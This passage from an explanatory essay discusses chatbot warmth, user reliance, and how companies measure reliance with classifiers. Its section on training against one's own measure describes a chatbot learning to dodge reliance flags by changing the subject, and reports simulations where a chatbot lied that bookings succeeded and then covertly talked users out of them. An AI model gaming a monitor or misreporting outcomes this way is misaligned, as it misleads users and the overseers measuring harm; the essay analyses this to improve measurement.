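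But that experiment measured how people judged a quarrel, not how attached they became to the chatbot. Together with Kirk and colleagues' results, it suggests that agreement distorts judgement and that warmth can increase attachment. If so, a warm chatbot that encourages human contact might still leave some people more attached than a cool one would, though most of them may be no worse off.

Encouraging human contact can also hurt or annoy people. Someone who has just left a violent family doesn't need a suggestion to ring home, and someone with no friends may hear the advice as a reproach. Repeating it every night will annoy people who only want to talk about something like football.

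The dispute is over whether reliant users need the warmth itself or the constant agreement and availability that usually come with it. Researchers could test this by recruiting people who regularly seek comfort from a chatbot and randomly assigning them a warm version, a warm version that also encourages human contact, or a cooler one. After a few months, they could compare how often participants in each group saw friends and how they coped during a day without the chatbot. Until someone runs such a trial, companies have better reasons to remove flattery and possessive replies than to remove warmth.

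### Training against one's own measure

A company that uses a classifier to estimate how many users are reliant might also use it in training, by rewarding the chatbot when fewer of its conversations get flagged. This would probably lower the estimated prevalence, but it might not reduce reliance.

The classifier can only detect what appears in the chat. The chatbot could avoid flags by helping Nadia need it less, but it could more easily change the subject whenever she says she can't sleep without talking to it. She would soon stop saying so and go on writing every night. This could happen without anyone planning it, because training rewards whatever lowers the number of flags.

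If 0.15% of users are reliant and a classifier has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 99.99%, it flags about 0.13% of all users. If training the chatbot makes the signs of reliance harder to see and sensitivity drops to 40%, the classifier flags about 0.07%. The company could then report that reliance had nearly halved, even though the same users still relied on the chatbot.

Williams and colleagues found a similar effect in their simulations. In one, a chatbot that couldn't complete a booking learned to tell users it had succeeded, because users rewarded good news. When the researchers used a language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the chatbot stopped lying about bookings but learned to talk people out of making them, which was harder to detect. In the therapy setting, adding ordinary safety training improved the chatbot's scores on standard tests but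 did little to reduce harmful replies.

The error can also go the other way. If a company trains its chatbot to ask people how they manage without it, more users will describe their reliance, and the classifier will flag more of them. The measured rate would then rise even though the chatbot was handling the subject better.

Companies can reduce the problem by keeping the measure separate from the training. OpenAI does something like this when it tests whether GPT-6 Astra resists jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety rules. In one set of tests, half of the prompts come from an attacking model that OpenAI didn't use to produce training data. For reliance, a company could train with one classifier and measure with another, built by a different team. Both classifiers would still depend on what users write to the chatbot, so the company should also regularly ask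 a random sample of users how they cope when the chatbot is unavailable. Training can teach a chatbot to steer conversations away from reliance, but it can't so easily change how users answer that question.
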